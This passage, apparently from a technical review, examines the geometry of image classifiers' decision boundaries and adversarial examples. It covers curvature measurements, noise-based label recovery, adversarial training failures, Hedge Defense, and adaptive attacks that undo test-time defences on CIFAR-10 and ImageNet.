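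All this is an inference from label counts, not a measurement of the boundary, and it has several complications:

- A positive average doesn't guarantee a high recovery rate, since a few large changes could produce it.
- With many classes, noise may favour a third class over both of the others. This could explain some all-or-nothing results, but not a high rate of return to the original class.
- Clipping noisy pixel values to the valid range makes the noise asymmetric. If an attack has pushed a pixel to 0, noise can only raise it, which partly reverses the attack.
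- A ReLU network is linear within each of its polytopes, so its Hessian there is zero. *The Geometry of Deep Networks* (2019) locates the curvature of such a network's boundary in the angles between adjacent flat pieces. The trace then has to describe the network's output after averaging over the scale of the noise, which includes the effect of those angles.

### Measurements of curvature

Direct measurements agree with the inferred direction of the bend. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, used DeepFool to find the nearest boundary point to each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, for two networks. At each point z, they computed the curvature in every direction v along the boundary as

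κ(z, v) = vᵀHv / (‖v‖² · ‖∇F(z)‖)

where F is the difference between the two classes' logits and H is now its Hessian. By their sign convention, a negative curvature means that the boundary bends away from the natural image.

The curvature was close to zero in most directions and mostly negative in the rest. Fawzi and colleagues also found more negative than positive curvature in other networks and on ImageNet. The natural image's class therefore fills more than half of the space around a typical nearby boundary point, as the recovery of FAB images also suggests. Because the curvature is spread unevenly, the sphere of radius 23 describes only an average.

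An earlier version of the paper by the same researchers, *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017), used this imbalance to detect adversarial images. Seen from the other side, the same boundary has the opposite curvature, so the average should change sign when DeepFool carries an image across. On the two CIFAR-10 networks, the sign identified 94% to 97% of natural images and 93% to 96% of perturbed ones. (The paper's text and table disagree about which sign belongs to which group, but not that the signs differ.)

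The researchers averaged vᵀHv over random directions along the boundary, with H scaled by the gradient, to avoid computing every curvature. This estimates the same trace that determines the average effect of noise, except that it scales H and leaves out the direction across the boundary. To repair an image, they chose the class with the highest average curvature relative to the current label. This recovered the original label for 92% of DeepFool images on GoogLeNet, 88% on CaffeNet and 74% on VGG-19, all trained on ImageNet. Detection became less accurate when they made the perturbations two or five times as long, so curvature helps a defender mainly when the attack stops near the boundary.

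In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier methods estimated curvature inaccurately, and they derive a new formula. For ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks, they still found mostly negative average curvature near natural images, though every boundary point they measured curved positively in some directions and negatively in others. The boundary was also more curved near adversarial images than at points between two test images.

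### Paths and neighbourhoods

If adversarial images lay in isolated pockets, any path from one of them to a natural image with the same predicted label would have to pass through another class. Fawzi and colleagues looked for paths that stay within one class. They drew a straight line between two images that CaffeNet gave the same label. If the line left the class, they moved its midpoint back in by the smallest change they could find, then repeated the procedure on each half.

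The researchers tested 1,000 pairs of each of three kinds: two natural images, a natural image and an adversarial one, and a natural image and an image of random pixels perturbed until the classifier gave it the natural image's label. They found a path for every pair, and on average the paths were about 0.01% longer than a straight line. They checked closely spaced points along each path. This is strong evidence that the paths stay within the class's region, but a path could still leave it briefly between two checked points.

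An adversarial image labelled "piano" thus seems to belong to the same connected region as photographs of pianos, but the region has a complicated shape. A random mixture of two images from one class kept its label about 80% of the time, but mixtures of five or more usually didn't. A connected region can still have narrow parts, so the paths don't show how much room there is around an adversarial image.

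Paiton and colleagues measured distances to the decision boundary from original images rather than from adversarial examples. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, they found the nearest point on the boundary, then the nearest one in a direction at a right angle to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. They also tested 100 random mixtures of these directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions, and the boundary was usually close along the mixtures too.

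This contradicts the idea that adversarial images are isolated or that the boundary reaches natural images only in sharp spikes. It also extends Tramèr and colleagues' count of adversarial directions to the space between them. The boundary looks somewhat closer than it is because Paiton and colleagues left out boundary points with invalid pixel values. For the ordinarily trained network, they could report distances for as few as 40% of the random directions.

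### Why natural images withstand strong noise

Classifiers tend to label natural images the same way after noise is added, which seems hard to reconcile with a boundary that is close to those images in many directions. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, trained a separate network for each of the 45 pairs of classes in CIFAR-10. They found the smallest step along the loss gradient that changed an image's label, then tried 2,000 random perturbations up to ten times as long. Even at ten times the length, most random perturbations did not change the label.

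The number of dimensions explains this. In d dimensions, only about 1/√d of the noise's length lies in any fixed direction, so the noise has to be √d times as long as the margin to cross a flat boundary even 16% of the time. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55, so noise ten times as long as the margin has less than a one in ten million chance of crossing it. For a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, √d is about 443. Fifty adversarial directions hardly change this, because the space has thousands of dimensions.

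Sutton and colleagues prove a similar result for a simple model. Two classes fill balls of radius 1 in n dimensions, with centres 2ε apart and a flat boundary halfway between them. If the points are spread uniformly, a random perturbation of length up to δ causes an error with a probability of at most

(1 − (ε / (1 + δ))²)^(n/2)

With ε = 0.05 and δ = 2.5, this limit is about two in a billion for the larger colour image, which has n = 196,608 values. For CIFAR-10 it is 73%, too loose to be useful. Most points still lie only about ε from the boundary, so an attacker who knows the direction needs a perturbation barely longer than ε.

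When Sutton and colleagues removed the gap in a related model, random perturbations caused errors much more often, and adding dimensions hardly reduced the errors. Even a small margin therefore protects a natural image from noise, but an image that DeepFool has moved just past the boundary has almost no margin.

Sutton and colleagues also argue that their result explains why adversarial images are fragile. Misclassified points make up an exponentially small fraction of the ball around a natural image, so a small change should move an adversarial image out of this set. But the fraction is small only because the ball is centred on the natural image. In their model, the misclassified points in the ball belong to a half-space that extends far beyond it, and adding noise to a point well inside that half-space rarely moves it out. The small fraction explains why adversarial images are hard to find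 at random, but in this model they would be fragile only if they lay close to the boundary.

### Directions that serve both classification and attack

One perturbation may work on many images if the region of the wrong class lies close to those images in similar directions. Fawzi and colleagues collected the 200 directions in which a CIFAR-10 network's decision boundary was most curved across 100 training images. The boundary was also unusually curved in these directions near images they hadn't used. For two networks, the part of an adversarial perturbation inside this 200-dimensional space had 64% and 60% of the perturbation's length. The share was 25% for random noise and about 10% for the difference between two natural images. Noise confined to this space also caused more errors than noise outside it.

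In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) studied how a network uses such directions when nobody is attacking it. For each class, they moved images from other classes to its boundary and averaged the Hessians there. Each eigenvalue of the average describes how the boundary curves along the direction given by its eigenvector. They then added different amounts of these directions, one at a time, to natural images.

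Larger changes along the most positively curved directions moved more images into the chosen class, whatever the images originally showed. For example, a faint diamond pattern made the classifier label a deer as a frog. Either adding or subtracting the pattern could have this effect, which makes sense if the boundary bends around the images on both sides. Changes along negatively curved directions moved images out of the class, and changes along flat directions had little effect.

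Jetley and colleagues conclude that networks classify natural images using the same directions that attackers use to fool them. Suppressing a network's response to these directions should therefore make it less accurate as well as less vulnerable. This supports the view that adversarial examples lie in broad regions rather than in pockets around individual images. It also expresses in geometric terms the claim by Ilyas and colleagues that some perturbations contain useful features. However, a perturbation that works on many images is usually much larger than one made for a single image, so the shared directions don't account for every small perturbation.

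Networks can be vulnerable to adversarial perturbations without having learned any features. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves this for untrained two-class convolutional networks with random weights. For typical inputs, one gradient step of length proportional to ‖x‖/√d changes the predicted class with a probability of at least 95%. This ratio is the root-mean-square pixel value, so it doesn't grow with the number of pixels, although ‖x‖ does.

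The main idea of the proof is that the output changes almost linearly near the image. With high probability, three conditions hold:

- The output at x is at most a in absolute value.
- Its gradient at x has a length of at least C.
- The gradient changes by at most C/3 anywhere within a distance 2a/C of x.

The gradient's length therefore stays at least 2C/3. Following it for a distance of 2a/C changes the output by at least 4a/3, enough to reverse its sign. Under the same conditions, the gradient turns by less than 20 degrees within that distance, so any boundary there must be a fairly smooth sheet rather than the wall of a small pocket.

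The result covers networks of fixed depth with smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU, and training could change the geometry. But there is no reason to expect two independent random networks to share adversarial directions. A broad region of the wrong class can therefore lie close to an image in one network and not in another.

### Distant images that keep their label

Second perturbations usually start from an image the classifier already mislabels. In *A New Type of Adversarial Examples*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead start from a natural image and ask how far they can change it before it loses the correct label. They repeatedly lower the loss for the correct class while moving the image at least a set distance from where it started. The results show how far the region of a class extends, though they are not adversarial examples by the definition used here, because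 the change is large and the label stays the same.

With perturbations of 80 intensity steps out of 255, the ImageNet network Inception v3 still gave the original label to about 65% to 91% of the images, depending on the method. Three other networks gave the original label to fewer than 5%.

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, added a comparison with people. A CIFAR-10 network kept the correct label, with almost full confidence, on images at an L2 distance of 16 from the originals (a root-mean-square change of about 74 intensity steps). In a pilot with five participants, people correctly labelled 85% of natural images but only 8% of these altered ones, for which they usually answered that they couldn't tell. The 8% figure is very uncertain because it comes from 12 judgements, though accuracy fell steeply as the distance increased.

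A second CIFAR-10 network still recognised 48.5% of the most distant images, but only 14.5% of images with random noise of the same length. The altered images evidently kept some information that both networks could use. On ImageNet, the share that a second network recognised fell from 81% to zero as the distance grew. A network's class region can therefore extend far from any recognisable picture in directions that are mainly specific to that network. This agrees with the paths Fawzi and colleagues found between photographs and perturbed random pixels.

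### Which picture fits which attack

The idea that adversarial images lie in isolated pockets fits the evidence worst. Adversarial images connect to natural images of the wrong class, and the boundary stays close to natural images across whole sets of directions. These findings don't rule out an occasional pocket, but noise can restore most of the correct labels even if there are no pockets.

Images from minimal-perturbation attacks, such as FAB, DeepFool and C&W with κ = 0, are better described as lying in a thin layer just past a long, gently curved boundary. The layer is thin because these attacks stop once they cross the boundary, not because the wrong class's region is thin.

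PGD images and C&W images with a high κ fit a broad region of the wrong class better, because the attack moves them far enough past the boundary that curvature and noise can't easily bring them back. Ordinary PGD images often lie in a region that other networks also assign to the wrong class. Nakkiran's images fool one network almost as reliably as ordinary PGD images do, but they don't fool others, so they seem to lie in regions that only that network assigns to the wrong class. How far past the boundary they lie is unknown, because he tested them on other networks but not with noise.

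## What second perturbations show about adversarial training

Most of the second perturbations described so far acted on images that had fooled an ordinary network. Adversarial training changes the network so that fewer small perturbations fool it. Some still do, and the question is whether a second perturbation can correct the resulting errors.

### What the training objective asks for

Mądry and colleagues state the aim of adversarial training as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

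min over θ of E over (x, y) [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ denotes the network's parameters, and (x, y) is a training image with its correct label. The inner problem is to find the perturbation within ε that raises the loss most. The outer problem is to adjust the parameters to lower this worst-case loss, averaged over the training images. In practice, PGD approximates the worst-case perturbations, and ordinary gradient descent updates the parameters using the perturbed images.

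The adversarial training objective only covers points within ε of a training image. In the L-infinity norm, these points fill a box around the image, and the network should give the right label everywhere in the box. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial robustness, notes that this generally takes a larger network than labelling the images alone. The boxes are small. With ε = 4/255 and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, every point in the box is within about 6.1 of the centre in the L2 norm, while two ImageNet images are typically about 130 apart. Nearly all of the space lies outside the boxes, where the objective does not constrain the network's output.

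A second perturbation starts where adversarial training has already failed, at an image x′ within ε of x that the classifier mislabels. If the second perturbation is also limited to size ε, it can end as far as 2ε from x. The training objective doesn't define the correct label for images between ε and 2ε from x.

Most second perturbations end up in this outer region. Suppose the attack has changed every value by the full ε, and the defender adds uniform noise of up to ε. Each value then has an even chance of staying inside the original box, so the chance that all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image stay inside is one in 2^3072.

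But the original image, which the network labelled correctly, lies within ε of x′, so some second perturbation of the same size will always restore the right label, though the defender has to find it.

### Retraining and the new adversarial images it leaves

Adversarial training can also involve repeated attacks. A defender can attack a network, add the resulting images to the training data with their correct labels, and retrain. The retrained network will have new adversarial images, which the defender can find and add as well. Each of these attacks starts from a natural image and targets a newly trained network, whereas a second attack starts from an image that is already adversarial and targets the same network. A network could do well on one test and badly on the other.

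The min-max objective builds the retraining loop into every training step, because PGD always attacks the current version of the network. This works only if the attack is strong enough. PGD needs several gradient calculations per training step, so researchers have tried to save time by using a single FGSM step instead.

Teymourian and colleagues describe a way single-step training can fail, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy against PGD suddenly falls to nearly zero, often within one pass through the training data, while accuracy against FGSM rises and can exceed accuracy on clean images.

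One network trained with a fixed budget of 8/255 stayed accurate against FGSM with a step of 6/255, but its accuracy dropped sharply when the step was only 2/255. The network had learned the right labels near the points the training attack reached, but wrong ones closer to the natural image. Shrinking an FGSM image's perturbation could therefore turn a right label into a wrong one.

The remedies mostly make the training attack less predictable or keep the loss surface smooth. In 2020, Wong and colleagues started FGSM from a random point, and in 2022, de Jorge and colleagues used stronger noise. Other methods add a penalty when gradients at nearby points differ, or when an attack lowers the loss instead of raising it. A third group adapts the step size.

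Teymourian and colleagues' own method, SORA (2026), adapts the step using gradients that training already computes. It compares the slope of the loss at the start of the step with the slope at the end, along the direction of the attack. If a reference step α₀ leaves a fraction v of the original slope, and the slope keeps falling at the same rate, the loss peaks at a step of

α* = α₀ / (1 − v)

A longer step would pass the peak. SORA caps α* at a maximum and draws a separate step between zero and α* for each pixel value, so the network can't adapt to one fixed distance.

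The same gradients give an early warning of the collapse. The researchers measure the cosine of the angle between the gradients before and after the attack step. In one CIFAR-10 run, this cosine began to fall around batch 3,775, while the accuracies against FGSM and PGD didn't visibly separate until around batch 3,825. They report that SORA prevents the collapse across datasets and network designs with the same settings.

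Older remedies can fail when the budget grows. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares training methods at four increasing budgets on CIFAR-100. N-FGSM is the method with stronger noise, and N-AAER adds a penalty on attacks that behave abnormally. The table shows accuracy against AutoAttack.

| Training method | Smallest budget | Second | Third | Largest budget |
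|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 22.68% | 14.57% | 10.30% | 0.00% |
| N-AAER | 22.93% | 14.73% | 10.35% | 3.46% |
| PGD | 23.78% | 15.61% | 10.93% | 4.13% |

N-FGSM came within about a percentage point of PGD training at the first three budgets, then collapsed completely at a larger one. A single-step method can therefore look almost as good as PGD training, which takes more computation, if it is tested only at smaller budgets.

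### Attacking every class at once

Even successful adversarial training usually leaves a considerable share of images open to attack. Wu and colleagues tried to get some of these images classified correctly with Hedge Defense, a second attack designed for adversarially trained networks. Random noise had corrected the classification of many images from attacks that stop early, but few from PGD, so they looked for a perturbation that would work better than noise.

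An ordinary second attack, which raises the loss for the current label, would spoil clean images. Hedge Defense instead raises the loss for all classes at once. For an incoming image x′, it looks for

x_hed = argmax over ‖x″ − x′‖∞ ≤ ε_d of Σ_c L(f(x″), c)

where c runs over every class and ε_d is the defender's budget. The procedure has four steps:

1. Add uniform noise of up to ε_d to the incoming image.
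2. Calculate the loss for each class, add the losses together, and move every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the total.
3. Bring the image back within ε_d of x′ if it has left that range.
4. Repeat the second and third steps, then classify the result.

In the main tests, the attacker and the defender both had a budget of 8/255, and the defender took 20 steps of 4/255.

Adversarial training repeatedly lowers the loss for the true class throughout the box around each image, which should leave that loss fairly flat. It doesn't do the same for the wrong classes, so their losses should be steeper. If a second perturbation attacks all classes at once, the losses for the wrong classes should rise more, leaving the true class with the highest score.

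The formula also has a second reading. For C classes,

Σ_c L(f(x″), c) = C · KL(u, f(x″)) + C · log C

where u is the uniform prediction, which gives every class the same probability. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The last term is constant, so Hedge Defense moves the image towards more decisive predictions. Wu and colleagues reason that attacks tend to leave the network unsure, and that leaving this state may lead back to the confident prediction the network made for the natural image.

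### A gap in the explanation

Neither reading explains why the decisive prediction should be right, and with only two classes it would usually be wrong. If the leading class has probability p, the slope of its loss is proportional to 1/p and the slope of the other class's loss is proportional to 1/(1 − p), so the leading class always has the flatter loss. For an adversarial image the leading class is the wrong one, so Hedge Defense would push the image deeper into the wrong class. It would do the same to the fixed-budget image in the straight-boundary example.

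Wu and colleagues give a two-class example in which the method works, but there it lowers raw scores instead of raising the losses in the formula. The input is a single number x, and the correct label is +1 when x is positive and −1 when it is negative. The true class's score has a gentle slope, and the other class's score has a steep one. The learned boundary has shifted slightly, from 0 to ζ. An attack can therefore move an input from just above ε to between 0 and ζ, where the network gives the label −1.

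Lowering both scores together moves the input to the right, because the wrong class's score falls faster in that direction. A move of ε returns it to its starting point. But the slopes in this example change at the true boundary, not the learned one, so the defender can already infer the correct label from them. If the scores went through a softmax first, the method would move the input to the left and keep the wrong label.

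Real classifiers have more classes, and the gradient of the total loss is then

C · Σᵢ (pᵢ − 1/C) · ∇Zᵢ

Hedge Defense pushes up every class with an above-average probability and pushes down the rest. Suppose a ten-class classifier gives an image 50% "piano", 42% "bagel" and 1% for each of the other classes. Hedge Defense raises both "piano" and "bagel", with somewhat more weight on "piano". "Bagel" can overtake "piano" only if the directions that suppress the other eight classes happen to favour "bagel".

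The experiments suggest that adversarial training often makes the loss flatter for the true class than for the wrong class. On the adversarially trained TRADES network, Wu and colleagues compared how steeply the two losses could change near each image. The true class's loss was generally flatter for images that Hedge Defense corrected, and steeper for the few correctly classified images that it caused the network to get wrong. This supports the premise about flatness, but it doesn't establish how often the premise holds for images that an attacker chose with the defence in mind.

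### How much Hedge Defense recovered

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the best network that Wu and colleagues tested, a network trained with TRADES, and a network with ordinary training. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all nine attacks.

| Network | Second perturbation | Clean images | PGD | AutoAttack | Worst of nine attacks |
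|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best tested | None | 91.10% | 69.16% | 66.16% | 66.15% |
| Best tested | Noise | 90.82% | 69.34% | 67.76% | 66.24% |
| Best tested | Hedge Defense | 90.62% | 71.43% | 72.66% | 68.61% |
| TRADES | None | 84.92% | 55.83% | 53.09% | 53.06% |
| TRADES | Noise | 84.69% | 56.03% | 54.51% | 53.02% |
| TRADES | Hedge Defense | 83.99% | 58.99% | 61.28% | 56.21% |
| Ordinary training | None | 94.78% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
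| Ordinary training | Noise | 91.32% | 0.00% | 1.20% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary training | Hedge Defense | 91.50% | 0.00% | 1.25% | 0.00% |

Hedge Defense did no better than noise on the ordinary network. It outperformed noise only after adversarial training, as the premise implies. On ImageNet, it raised one adversarially trained network's accuracy against a 100-step PGD attack from 33.18% to 38.54%.

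Hedge Defense raises accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points in the worst-case column, which is a better guide than the best-known result, a rise from 66.16% to 72.66% against AutoAttack. The attack had lowered this network's accuracy by about 25 points, so Hedge Defense recovered roughly a tenth of the loss, while lowering accuracy on clean images by half a point.

AutoAttack also became weaker than PGD once the defence was on, which is odd because it combines four strong attacks. Later critics traced this to the AutoAttack software, which returns the original image unchanged when it fails to fool a network. Against the best network, it fails on about two thirds of the test images, so Hedge Defense would have received clean copies of these. PGD returns its failed attempts, which may lie so close to the decision boundary that the defence can push them across it to a wrong label.

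Against C&W on TRADES, the defence clearly helped with any budget ε_d from 4/255 to 32/255. At the upper end, an image could finish up to 40/255 from the original, five times the usual training budget. Adversarial training evidently affects the classifier well beyond the boxes used in the training objective, though nothing guarantees this.

### Whether perturbations of robust networks are easier to reverse

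If adversarial training makes the region around an image more orderly, a second attack targeting the true label should return to the original image more easily. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested this on ImageNet in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness*. They first ran an untargeted PGD attack with ten steps of 2/255 and a budget of 16/255. They then ran a targeted attack with the same settings from the adversarial image towards the correct label, and measured how far the result was from the natural image.

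| Network | Training | Distance after first attack | Distance after second attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 9.72 | 13.57 |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 18.69 | 11.45 |
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 9.56 | 13.40 |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 18.34 | 12.68 |
| DenseNet-161 | Ordinary | 9.67 | 13.51 |
| DenseNet-161 | Adversarial | 18.55 | 13.26 |

The second attack moved the images back towards the originals on adversarially trained networks and farther away on ordinary ones. Ren and colleagues call the first group more recoverable. But the final distances differ much less than the starting distances. The first attack had moved images nearly twice as far on the adversarially trained networks, so there was more to undo.

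These images have 150,528 values. If every value moved up or down by 2/255 at random at each step, the image would be about 9.6 from where it began after ten steps and about 13.6 after twenty. The distances for ordinary networks are almost exactly these. The gradient's signs must change so much from one step to the next that the steps hardly reinforce one another, and the second attack moves the image at nearly a right angle to the first.

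On the robust networks, the first attack covered about three quarters of the maximum distance its budget allowed, so its steps mostly pointed in similar directions. The second attack then reversed part of that movement. A smoother loss surface would explain both findings, and Wu and colleagues also assume one for the true class.

Ren and colleagues explain the difference by how parts of an image work together. They divided each image into 256 patches and measured the interaction between two patches, i and j, in the presence of a set S of others:

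Δv(i, j, S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

Here v is the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the true class when given only the listed patches. The interaction is positive if adding both patches raises v by more than the sum of their separate contributions. Its order is the number of patches in S, so low orders describe simple local patterns and high orders describe patterns that depend on most of the picture.

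Attacks on an ordinary ResNet-18 mainly disturbed high-order interactions. Interactions of orders up to half the number of patches accounted for about 5% of the measured change, compared with about 27% in the adversarially trained version. The researchers argue that a local pattern is easier to restore because it depends on fewer other perturbed patches. They present this as a partial explanation and didn't test it directly, for example by perturbing only high-order or only low-order patterns and comparing how well each could be reversed.

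In another experiment, Ren and colleagues tested whether they could restore the correct prediction without using the true label. They stopped PGD as soon as it succeeded, then removed parts of the adversarial images. The table shows how often the classifier returned to the right label. The first method covers one large square, and the others replace randomly chosen pixels with the average of their surroundings.

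| Network | Training | Square removed | 10% of pixels | 30% of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 7.12% | 19.62% | 44.14% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 23.92% | 22.46% | 39.18% |
| DenseNet-161 | Ordinary | 11.32% | 27.16% | 56.35% |
| DenseNet-161 | Adversarial | 35.65% | 24.65% | 45.74% |

Covering a square worked much better on the robust networks, but replacing 30% of the pixels worked better on the ordinary ones. Without the label, recovery depends on both the kind of change and how the network was trained.

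### What remained after attackers took the defence into account

Wu and colleagues expected Hedge Defense to work even against attackers who knew about it. They argued that such an attacker would need a whole neighbourhood of wrong labels, or one in which the true class was steeper, and that either should be harder to find than a single wrong point. The defence withstood the informed attacks they tried.

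Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, built a stronger attack. They had no official code for the defence, so they wrote their own version from the description. Their attack, a form of PGD with an adaptive step size, aimed at five wrong classes in turn. At every step it ran a shortened Hedge Defense on the image, calculated the gradient at the result, and applied that gradient to the image as if the defence had changed nothing. It averaged over four runs to allow for the random start. They then tested the finished images on the full 20-step defence.

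The table shows accuracy on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for three adversarially trained networks. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under both the informed attack and the uninformed one.

| Network from | Without Hedge Defense | With it, uninformed attack | With it, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues | 63.0% | 65.9% | 61.0% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 59.2% | 65.5% | 59.2% |
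| Andriushchenko and Flammarion | 45.0% | 54.1% | 45.2% |

The uninformed attack reproduced gains of about 3 to 9 percentage points. In the worst case, one network did slightly worse than without the defence, one was unchanged, and the third gained only 0.2 points, or two images out of 1,000.

Hedge Defense follows a set procedure, so the attacker only needs to find an image from which that procedure usually ends at a wrong label, rather than a whole neighbourhood of wrong labels. The network and the defence together form a new classifier, which nobody had trained against its own worst perturbations. This connects the two regresses, because a defence that perturbs images a second time has adversarial images of its own.

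Croce and colleagues tested nine defences that adapt to each image, seven of which change the image before classifying it. The table shows these seven defences' accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, and their running time as a multiple of the network's own.

| Defence by | Accuracy its designers reported | Network alone | With defence, in the new test | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
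| Wu and colleagues | 65.70% | 63.0% | 61.0% | 46× |
| Alfarra and colleagues | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Mao and colleagues | 63.83% | 59.4% | 58.4% | 407× |
| Hwang and colleagues | 52.65% | 49.3% | 43.8% | 40× |
| Qian and colleagues | 65.07% | 7.7% | 12.6% | 4× |
| Shi and colleagues | 51.02% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 518× |
| Yoon and colleagues | 69.71% | 0.0% | 33.7% | 176× |

None of the four defences built on a reasonably robust network improved it. The three built on weak networks helped, but the results remained far below what adversarial training achieves without a second perturbation. The largest real gain, from 0% to 33.7%, came from a defence that adds noise to the image and then cleans it with a generative model.

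The defence by Alfarra and colleagues raises the network's confidence in its current label, which is the opposite of what a second attack does. Croce and colleagues point out that this can't move an image out of the wrong class. The defence appeared to help because it disrupted attacks that rely on the network's scores. An attack that used only the labels did equally well with and without it. In a two-class problem, Hedge Defense would behave in much the same way.

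These results are upper limits on robustness, because a better attack could lower them further. Croce and colleagues still consider this type of defence promising. They recommend testing it with attacks made for the unprotected network, attacks that use only its outputs, and attacks on the full defence, because the most effective attack varied from case to case.

### Where robust accuracy stands

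RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, leaves out networks that optimise at test time or use randomness. Hedge Defense does both, so the ranking measures what adversarial training achieves without a second perturbation. *VanillaBench* (2026) draws on 98 of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 models, with a budget of 8/255, and 30 of its ImageNet models, with a budget of 4/255. Scores on the two datasets aren't directly comparable, because the ImageNet budget is half as large.

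The best CIFAR-10 network in Wu and colleagues' 2021 study scored 66.16% against AutoAttack. In early 2025, the leading CIFAR-10 networks still scored no more than about 75%, and the leading CIFAR-100 networks no more than about 45%. The newest CIFAR-10 model in the *VanillaBench* collection dates from 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a very large network by Bartoldson and colleagues, also from 2024, first on CIFAR-10.

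Researchers have long disagreed about whether scale will close the gap. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* recounts a 2018 exchange between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both work on AI alignment. Christiano guessed that adversarial training would probably succeed with enough network capacity and data. Yudkowsky expected that no realistic amount of computing power would remove the errors. The slow improvement on CIFAR-10 since then doesn't show whether more capacity, data and computing power would remove the remaining errors, so it doesn't settle the disagreement.

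One way to estimate this is with scaling laws, which are curves fitted to the results of many training runs. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), from Bartoldson's group, combines them with a human evaluation. The human evaluation matters because robust accuracy always counts the original label as correct. If an attack changes what a picture appears to show, people will also label it differently, and 100% robust accuracy is no longer a sensible target.

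Attacks on robust networks can have this effect when the budget is large. Mądry and colleagues found that attacks on an adversarially trained MNIST network had to, for instance, erase part of the loop of a 9 to make it a 7 or a 4. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo attacked robust ImageNet networks with perturbations of up to 30 in the L2 norm. As *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes, people who saw the images for up to 0.8 seconds also changed their answers, while random perturbations of the same size had no effect. But a perturbation of 30 is about five times the largest the 4/255 budget allows, so this experiment doesn't show how often people would err within the usual limits.

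Second perturbations can't show where the human limit lies. If an attack has really turned a 9 into a 4, a second attack that brings back the label "9" restores the original label, but that label is now wrong for the picture. Second perturbations also provide no evidence about the errors that robust networks make on clean images, which came to about 9% for the best network in Wu and colleagues' study, or about how much more data and computing power would help.

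Uninformed tests of second perturbations suggest that some of the gap between clean and robust accuracy comes from images that a robust network could still label correctly at a nearby point. Using an informed attack with the same budget, Croce and colleagues found other images for which Hedge Defense no longer finds such a point. To close that part of the gap, a defender would probably have to train the network and the second perturbation together, against attacks on both.
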